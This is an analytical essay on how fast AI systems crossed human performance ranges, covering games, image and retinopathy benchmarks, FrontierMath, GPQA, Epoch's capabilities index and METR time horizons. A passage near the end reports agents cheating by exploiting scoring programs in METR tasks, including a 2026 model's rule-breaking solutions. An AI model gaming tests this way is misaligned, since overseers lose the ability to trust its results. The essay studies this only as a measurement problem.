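*Learning to Play* attributes around 2,000 of AlphaGo Zero's Elo points to search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero would be at about 3200, below Lee. DeepMind soon extended the same approach to other games with AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Given only the rules, AlphaZero reached superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours.

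### Less certain crossings

In draughts, the table's date for reaching the top marks a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* chose 1994 because the program Chinook drew six games that year with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer. Progress in draughts also has a definite end. Geller (2007) reported in *Checkmate for checkers* that Schaeffer and colleagues had made a program that nobody can beat and had shown that both sides can force a draw from the starting position. A program could still get better at exploiting weaker players' mistakes, but it could not score more than a draw against perfect play.

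The StarCraft dates combine two different games. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) takes the date for beginner-level play from the original 1998 game, relying on statements from people who write programs for it. The later date comes from StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. Players complained that AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person could. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thinks this is mostly correct.

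DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. With these limits, it finished in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on the European servers, but Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* notes that the very best players were still ahead. AlphaStar therefore reached the upper end of the human range in StarCraft, but there is no clear evidence that it passed the top.

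AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, where the human baseline also rests on the least data. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people took the test without training and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7% right, but scored below the best of the five. The upper baseline is one trained person, who got 94.9% of 1,500 images right. In 2015 a network called ResNet got 95.5% right. Its lead over the trained person is no larger than the standard error of that person's score, which is about 0.6 points because the sample was only 1,500 images.

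A better ImageNet score also did not mean better vision. AIhub (2024) reported that people still outperformed recognition models in real applications, even though the models did well on test sets designed to be difficult. Researchers had no measure of how hard an image was for people, so they could fail to notice that a test set contained too many easy images.

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases detected, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* averages the results of 14 ophthalmologists, which gives a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%. The first program, in 1996, had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 83.5%. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, about level with the eight ophthalmologists in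 Google's study. Johnson says crossing the human range took around ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

The results in between do not form a curve. One program of 2013 caught 97% of cases but cleared only 59% of healthy patients, a worse balance than in 1996. Developers can raise one rate by letting the other fall, and researchers tested the programs on different images. When researchers ran seven programs on the same 311,604 images from American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most were no better than human graders, according to a review in Retinal Physician. Google's program had reached expert level on its test images, but many products available to clinics had not reached it on ordinary patients.

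### Human–engine teams

After Deep Blue's victory, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners. This idea led to freestyle chess, in which teams could use any programs they liked. Two American amateurs won the first big online tournament in 2005, ahead of teams with grandmasters. The person's chess judgment often mattered little. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. People were still useful as verifiers after they had stopped producing the best moves.

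University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines (chess programs) playing alone. Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, evaluated the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Many of the best engine results came from matches with more thinking time than the teams had, so this comparison may understate what the people added.

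That advantage did not last. In a 2017 tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best human–engine team came third. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded from AlphaZero's results that the human partner now "adds absolutely nothing", though AlphaZero had not played against human–engine teams. By 2024 a program was also choosing between engines. People thus seem to have been able to improve on the best chess engine until roughly a decade after engines passed the champion.

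The forum post *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays a prediction by the writer Gwern that no human–machine partnership will stay useful for more than ten years. A commenter objected that most human work, unlike chess, lacks a fixed set of options and full information. In a small medical study that the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal images, and doctor and program together did better than either alone. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* adds that general ophthalmologists needed the program's help to match it, while retina specialists, who were already about as good as the program, began to exceed it with that help. Both groups took longer over each image.

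### What players learned from the engines

Human experts have also improved since AI passed them. In Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change after AlphaGo's victories until open-source programs and analysis tools let players see how an engine evaluated each option. The gains were concentrated in the first 50 moves. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of moves improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and that the improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained more. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players doing military service had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the military did.

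Some of the improvement in human play was copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched the engines' choices much more often since 2017. But *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) excluded every move that matched the engine's first choice and still found that the remaining moves had improved sharply. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, though the study could not establish that these new moves caused the improvement.

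The expert baseline can rise after AI crosses it. AI Impacts thinks that Magnus Carlsen's record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without engines. But the gap remains enormous. No human Go player has passed 3900 Elo, nearly 1,300 points below AlphaGo Zero. Even the best Go players had been far from the limit of what was possible, and Ke Jie said after losing to AlphaGo that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

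### From games to general systems

Grace argued in 2015 that if AI usually takes a long time to cross the human range in single skills, general AI should take some time to get from the least demanding jobs to AI research. Grace reasoned that combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, would not make overall progress much faster. AlphaZero weakens this argument. Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, and some of that time went into inventing methods that worked only for chess, but AlphaZero learned three games with one algorithm. Once a general method exists, a new field may need much less research of its own.

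But few fields suit this method as well as board games do. The rules are exact, a program can play itself as often as its owner can pay for, and every finished game has a definite result. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out that training required accurate simulations of millions of games, which many practical problems do not allow. A hospital, for example, cannot replay a treatment a million times. Even the retinopathy tests check answers imperfectly, because they treat the combined opinion of several experts as the truth. If a program spotted a sign of disease that the whole panel had missed, the test would count it as an error.

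The choice of fields also affects the crossing times. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only fields in which AI had already reached expert level or come close. The list probably leaves out the slowest cases, since a field in which AI entered the human range in 1960 and was still inside it in 2020 would have no completed crossing. It also leaves out very quick ones such as arithmetic, which Grace mentions. Competitive games may have an unusually wide human range, since people choose games that reward years of practice. Hardly anyone practises ImageNet, which may be one reason AI went from the untrained human level to the trained one in three years.

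The starting point matters just as much. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers often test programs only against experts, which makes it hard to say when AI passed beginners or average people. Even in chess, the 49-year figure depends on starting from a beginner's rating of 800. AI Impacts cites 1500 as the rating of an average player and 2200 as professional level. The top program on the Swedish list was already above 1500 in 1984, so the climb from average player to champion took at least 22 years. The top rating on the list passed 2200 in 1993, so the climb from professional to champion took 13 years.

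## Test scores around the expert baseline

A test score has to flatten before it reaches 100%, so where it starts to flatten matters. The curve should flatten near the expert baseline if experts are hard to surpass, or continue past the baseline and flatten close to 100% if the only limit is the test's maximum score.

On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, scores began to level off close to 100%. OpenAI's best models gained 53 percentage points between November 2023 and December 2025, passing both expert baselines (69.7% and 81.2%), then gained only about four points in the next nine months.

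Even this late slowdown comes mostly from the percentage scale, which stops at 100. The odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) have no upper limit. GPT-4's odds were 0.64, GPT-5.2's were 11.5 and GPT-6 Astra's were 26. They doubled about every six months up to GPT-5.2, and about every seven and a half months after that. Allowing for lucky guesses shortens the earlier doubling time to just under five months and hardly changes the later one. But Astra got only about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so a few mistakes make a large difference. With three fewer, the later doubling time would be four and a half months, and with three more it would be thirteen. Progress may therefore have slowed slightly near the top, or not at all.

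If the odds grew steadily, the models passed 69.7% around October 2024 and 81.2% around April 2025. These three scores are too far apart in time to show a pause of a few months at either baseline, but a lasting plateau there would have kept GPT-5.2 from reaching 92%.

### FrontierMath before and after the human contest

FrontierMath has a much lower human baseline, which leaves more room above it to see a bend in the curve. The 35% figure is the share of problems that expert teams solved between them in a contest that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced for 30 March 2025. Eight teams of four or five people worked on 23 problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19%, while o4-mini, one of the best models at the time, solved 22%. o4-mini's lead was less than one problem, and each problem it solved was also solved by at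 least one team.

Pooling the eight teams' answers effectively gives people eight attempts and the model one. But the contest may have understated what people can do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects and people would probably have solved more with more time.

Research-level problems also made up 70% of the contest, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. The same correction would have given o4-mini about 37% on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%, so the correction is not very reliable. Epoch settled on a human baseline of somewhere between 30% and 50%. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 50%, the top of that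 range.

Progress was even faster on Tier 4, an extra set of exceptionally hard problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch declared the tier saturated. In between, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A review by CodingFleet lists a developer-reported 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro.

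| Test | Problem set | Date | AI score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | November 2023 | 39% | 69.7% or 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | December 2025 | 92% | 69.7% or 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | September 2026 | 96.3% | 69.7% or 81.2% |
| FrontierMath contest | 23 problems | Spring 2025 | 22% | 19% (average team), 35% (all teams together) |
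| FrontierMath | Original set | Spring 2025 | 19% | Roughly 30–50% |
| FrontierMath | Original set | March 2026 | 50% | Roughly 30–50% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Original 50 problems | July 2025 | About 5% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Original 50 problems | October 2025 | 13% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Original 50 problems | April 2026 | 39.6% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Corrected 43 problems | September 2026 | 97.6% | None |

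The 35% and 97.6% scores do not belong on the same curve, because the contest had no Tier 4 problems and Epoch corrected or removed many problems between April and September 2026. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would almost certainly beat 35% on the easier contest problems, so AI has very probably passed the teams. But we cannot tell from these scores whether progress slowed or sped up as AI passed them.

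### Wrong answers and leaked questions

A score can also stop rising well below 100% because the answer key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. If each error made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original benchmark and 62% on its Tier 4.

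These errors may explain an apparent plateau. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined how many problems AI could solve given many attempts. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. That is almost exactly the share of problems without errors, so the models may have been running out of valid problems. The match could also be partly coincidence, because not every error changes the final answer.

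Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores without changing the rankings much. The correction therefore accounts for some of the jump from 39.6% to 97.6% on Tier 4. If only 62% of the original problems were sound, GPT-5.5 Pro had already solved more than 60% of the sound ones in April.

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, had a similar fault. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might score 84%.

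But CodingFleet lists developer-reported scores of 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9% for Claude models. A model can pass a faulty test by luck, or because it has seen the solution the test was written to accept. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that scores increasingly reflected training on the code projects the problems came from, rather than general coding ability.

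Leaked questions make progress look too fast at first and then too slow. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 70% instead of 40%. If its real ability then rises by 20 points to 60%, its score will rise by only 10 points, to 80%.

Leaks probably do not explain Astra's result on Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI says the company had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. The corrected tier has 41 private problems, and Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed only one. It must therefore have solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI had never seen.

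### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which they took from the evaluation reports of large AI developers. They call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible score. The definition excludes human performance because models can still differ clearly on a test after they all outperform people. They use "stagnation" for cases where the best models are indistinguishable but not close to the highest possible score, which is how a true plateau at expert level would look.

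To measure saturation, they compared the score of the best model on each benchmark, s₁, with that of the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Normally m would be the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number so that a few very large benchmarks would not distort the results. The index was at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

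The index depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the top five scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 93% to 96.3%. The index would be 0.86, well into the saturated range, but with the actual number of questions it would be 0.12. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual numbers, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not separate saturation from stagnation, and scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may have stalled for other reasons.

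Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index uses the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. But a larger test can also detect smaller differences. Benchmarks written by experts stayed unsaturated longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. Requiring open-ended answers did not help prevent saturation. Keeping the questions secret did not help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to draw a conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, harder questions and regular replacement of old ones.

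Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual tests, which use text questions that experts can answer within hours and a computer can grade, are now obsolete. One alternative is to use images. In an informal trial, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first needed. The task seemed to take people well under half an hour, and the best models got about 40% right. Another alternative is to set problems that nobody has solved, as Epoch does in FrontierMath Erdős. Such a test can measure ability above expert level, but it has no expert score to compare models against.

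### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum score, which makes it better for detecting a bend in the capability curve. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by 6 points a year.

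The table compares some of the record scores with Epoch's straight-line trend for reasoning models. Epoch fitted the line to models released up to June 2026, so the line's value for Astra is an extrapolation.

| Model | Release | ECI | Straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 |
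| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Every model in the table is less than two points from the line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose by about 15 points a year, or 16 if we use the score of 167 on Epoch's page about Astra. Small differences like this between scores for the same model are common, because Epoch estimates all the scores together and they can shift whenever it adds new results.

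The clearest bend in the longer record is upwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 and finds that growth was 90% faster afterwards. Ho and colleagues found that growth on their version of the scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in the same month. However, their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

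Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early scores on four measures and checked how well each predicted scores over the next six months. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Progress had sped up on the first three, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those scores best. Growth was steady on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

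None of the eight curves levelled off gradually, so this was mainly a test for acceleration, although two could have shown a slower second half. Epoch also warns that the speed-up may be limited to mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

Benchmark ceilings still limit the index to some extent. As models approach the maximum scores on older benchmarks, fewer benchmarks can separate the best models, and the index's estimates become less certain. The 90% interval for o1 was less than 3 points wide, while the one for Claude Fable 5 was more than 6. Progress among the best models would have to slow for several months before a bend in the curve could be distinguished from this uncertainty. Rankings also differ between the single-field versions of the index in Epoch AI's collection. Astra leads in mathematics with 170, but its 164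 in software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Placing people on the scale

The index doesn't include an expert baseline, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added one to Ho and colleagues' scale by treating groups of people as models.

| Group | Capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
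| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Close in early 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The lab places domain experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best ECI score rose 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to that model, and 15.0 points a year from there to Astra. If that placement is roughly right, the pace of progress barely changed when models reached expert level. The acceleration of 2024 came earlier, when the best models were about as good as skilled generalists, and the change in training methods explains it better than anything about human ability.

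The distance from domain experts to top performers is 1.99 units, the same as from average people to domain experts. By the lab's dates, AI would take about five years to cross this range, far longer than Yudkowsky's argument implies. However, the scale measures only how people do on tests that AI researchers chose.

The lab forecasts when models will reach the level of top performers by extending the recent trend in a straight line, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Several models appear in both the lab's results and the ECI, which allows a rough conversion that puts top performers at an ECI of about 180. Astra scores 166, and at 15 points a year the best models would reach 180 in the second half of 2027, so progress since the forecast is consistent with it. By the same conversion, the best models passed committees of experts around the end of 2025.

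The interval reflects uncertainty about the AI trend much better than uncertainty about human performance. Most groups have only two to four scores. The level for top performers rests on two scores of 90%, the gold medallist's on MATH and a top player's on GeoBench, the image test. The committee level combines the FrontierMath contest with a 79.6% rate of agreement among experts on a finance benchmark. One domain-expert score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. For skilled generalists, the lab used a score of 72.4% on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. That score came from computer science students who did not know the software.

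The lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, all tests of common sense, because including them ranked average people above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The scale rates questions as harder when AI does worse on them, and AI has long done poorly on many common-sense questions. Researchers have mostly given these questions to ordinary people, who do well on them, and difficult science tests to specialists. The fit does not account for the fact that a chemist could also answer the common-sense questions, or that the average person would fail the chemistry.

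To check this explanation, the lab filled in some of the missing scores with estimates. Most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should. Real scores for the same people on both kinds of test would be better evidence, but few exist.

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for AI systems, and vice versa. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that some models still advised walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. Such mistakes are becoming harder to find. Nine ordinary people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, and the best models had come close to that score within a year and a half. Epoch's Greg Burnham suspects that models would detect most of these errors during longer tasks, but short tests give them no chance to do so.

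## Long tasks and professional work

Short test questions don't measure whether a model can work on a project for hours, noticing and correcting its mistakes. METR's time horizons come closer to measuring this, because they are based on tasks that take skilled people between a second and 30 hours. The best model's horizon grew from a few minutes in March 2023 to more than a working day by early 2026, and the series shows no sign that growth slowed. But METR's standard tasks have results that a computer can check, and models do worse when people judge the work.

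### How METR builds the curve

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues therefore combined three sets of tasks. One consists of 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research-engineering problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplies most of the other tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

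Human working time puts all these tasks on one scale. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

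To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. The model then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can use. After more than 1,000 runs in all, reviewers look for cheating, and METR fits the success curve and reads the horizon from it. METR says the runs should in theory take about a day, but that the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

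METR counts work as a long task only if people could not easily divide it among themselves. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of peak quality than of throughput, and an agent does not get a longer horizon by working faster than people.

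An average success rate of 50% can hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, making six attempts at each task would raise the share it solved at least once from 50% to 66%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, six attempts would raise that share to 98%.

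### The horizon series

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and tested 14 models on it. The table compares some of the results with those from the original suite. The value for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released a month later, comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

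| Model | Release | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval for the newer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | about 720 | about 300–4,000 |

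Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. On the new suite, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024.

The two trends are based on mostly the same models, so this apparent acceleration came mainly from changes in those models' estimated horizons. The new suite lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks seems to affect the measured pace at least twice as much as the changes ErnestScribbler tried making to the human times.

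METR made another correction in March 2026, to its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. If the penalty is too strong, the fitted curve is too flat. For a model that completes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. According to METR's March note on its modelling, the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The January values in the table predate the correction.

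In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart is an incomplete record of the best models, since by August it still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses longer and more open-ended tasks, reportedly puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This lies between January's figures of 89 and 131 days, so there is no clear sign that growth has slowed or sped up since January. The three figures still imply quite different growth in horizons over a year, about sevenfold at 131 days, tenfold at 110 and seventeenfold at 89.

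### Few long tasks, wide intervals

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite. Experts estimated the length of the others.

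Adding these tasks narrowed the statistical intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But the intervals do not account for errors in the human times, and ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens them by 14%. Even the wider intervals would not account for a mistake that all the estimators made. If experts guess that long projects take half as long as they do, the longest horizons will be about half as long as they should be, however many such tasks METR adds.

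METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee explains that to make an estimate, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee warns that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

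Changing the software that runs the tests can also shift a model's horizon. When METR ran the original tasks on a new system, the estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates on the two systems, so the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably mostly chance.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* supports him with an example. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so Opus 4.5 had become better at long tasks without becoming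 noticeably more reliable at short ones.

These figures predate the March correction, and a curve that was too flat would have exaggerated the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If so, requiring 80% reliability delays when models reach a given task length but doesn't change the rate of growth. The delay is about two doublings if the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.4 doublings if it is about 11 times as long, as it was for Opus 4.5. At 131 days per doubling, the delay is between nine and fifteen months.

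Marcus also points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure 80% horizons, even for Mythos. By the same calculation, they would run out of room in another nine to fifteen months.

Cheating has also become a source of uncertainty. An agent may pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting solutions that broke the rules, and did not consider the figures robust. To see how much the counting can matter, suppose an agent solves 40% of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, its horizon is 5.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 10.7 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and 18.7 hours if cheating counts as success.

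Counting cheating as failure may understate what an agent could have done without cheating, because it may never try the intended solution once it finds a shortcut. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, which is unlikely if agents cheat more when a task is too hard.

### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included work that takes judgment to assess. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

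Models still show signs of progress at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are consistent with the finding that no design was useful if a design can pass METR's bar without being one its own staff would want to use.

In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Another task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Speedrun entries can be ranked by training time, but people have to judge the quality of an argument, and they often disagree.

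Disagreement among people probably does not explain why the models did worse. Suppose each person's rating is the argument's true quality plus a random error with the same variance. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.5, but a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at 0.71 with each person's. So if METR scores people and models by their agreement with other people's ratings, a model with excellent judgment should beat the human raters.

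The models may lack the ability to do this kind of work, or they may have had too little feedback to learn it. A programmer can find out in seconds whether her code passes its tests, so a model can practise that kind of task millions of times during training. But the designer of an evaluation may have to run it on several models and study the results before she knows whether it measures anything interesting.

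Evidence from software supports this explanation. METR found that agents did substantially worse on programming tasks when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Models are generally good at programming, and the lower scores came from the change in grading. One would expect this if training rewards the parts of a job that a test can check and ignores the rest.

Mathematics differs from evaluation design in that a proof checker can confirm every step of a finished proof. On the same day as METR's update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that the version for computers is more than 17 million lines long and that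 several independent programs accepted it. Finding such a proof takes judgment about which ideas to pursue, but since Alpöge worked on it too, it is hard to say how much of that judgment was Claude's.

Feedback thus seems to explain much of the gap, though this explanation overlaps with a lack of ability, since a model that gets no useful feedback in training may never acquire the ability. METR's researchers could help distinguish the two by commenting on the models' designs and letting the models revise them. If the designs quickly became useful, the models had mainly lacked information about what the researchers wanted, whereas a lack of ability would be more likely if the designs stayed poor after several rounds.

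A human baseline would help as well. METR's staff know which evaluations they have and what they still need, so they might reject most designs by capable outsiders too. Outside researchers could work from the same instructions as the models, and METR could score both sets of designs without knowing who made them.

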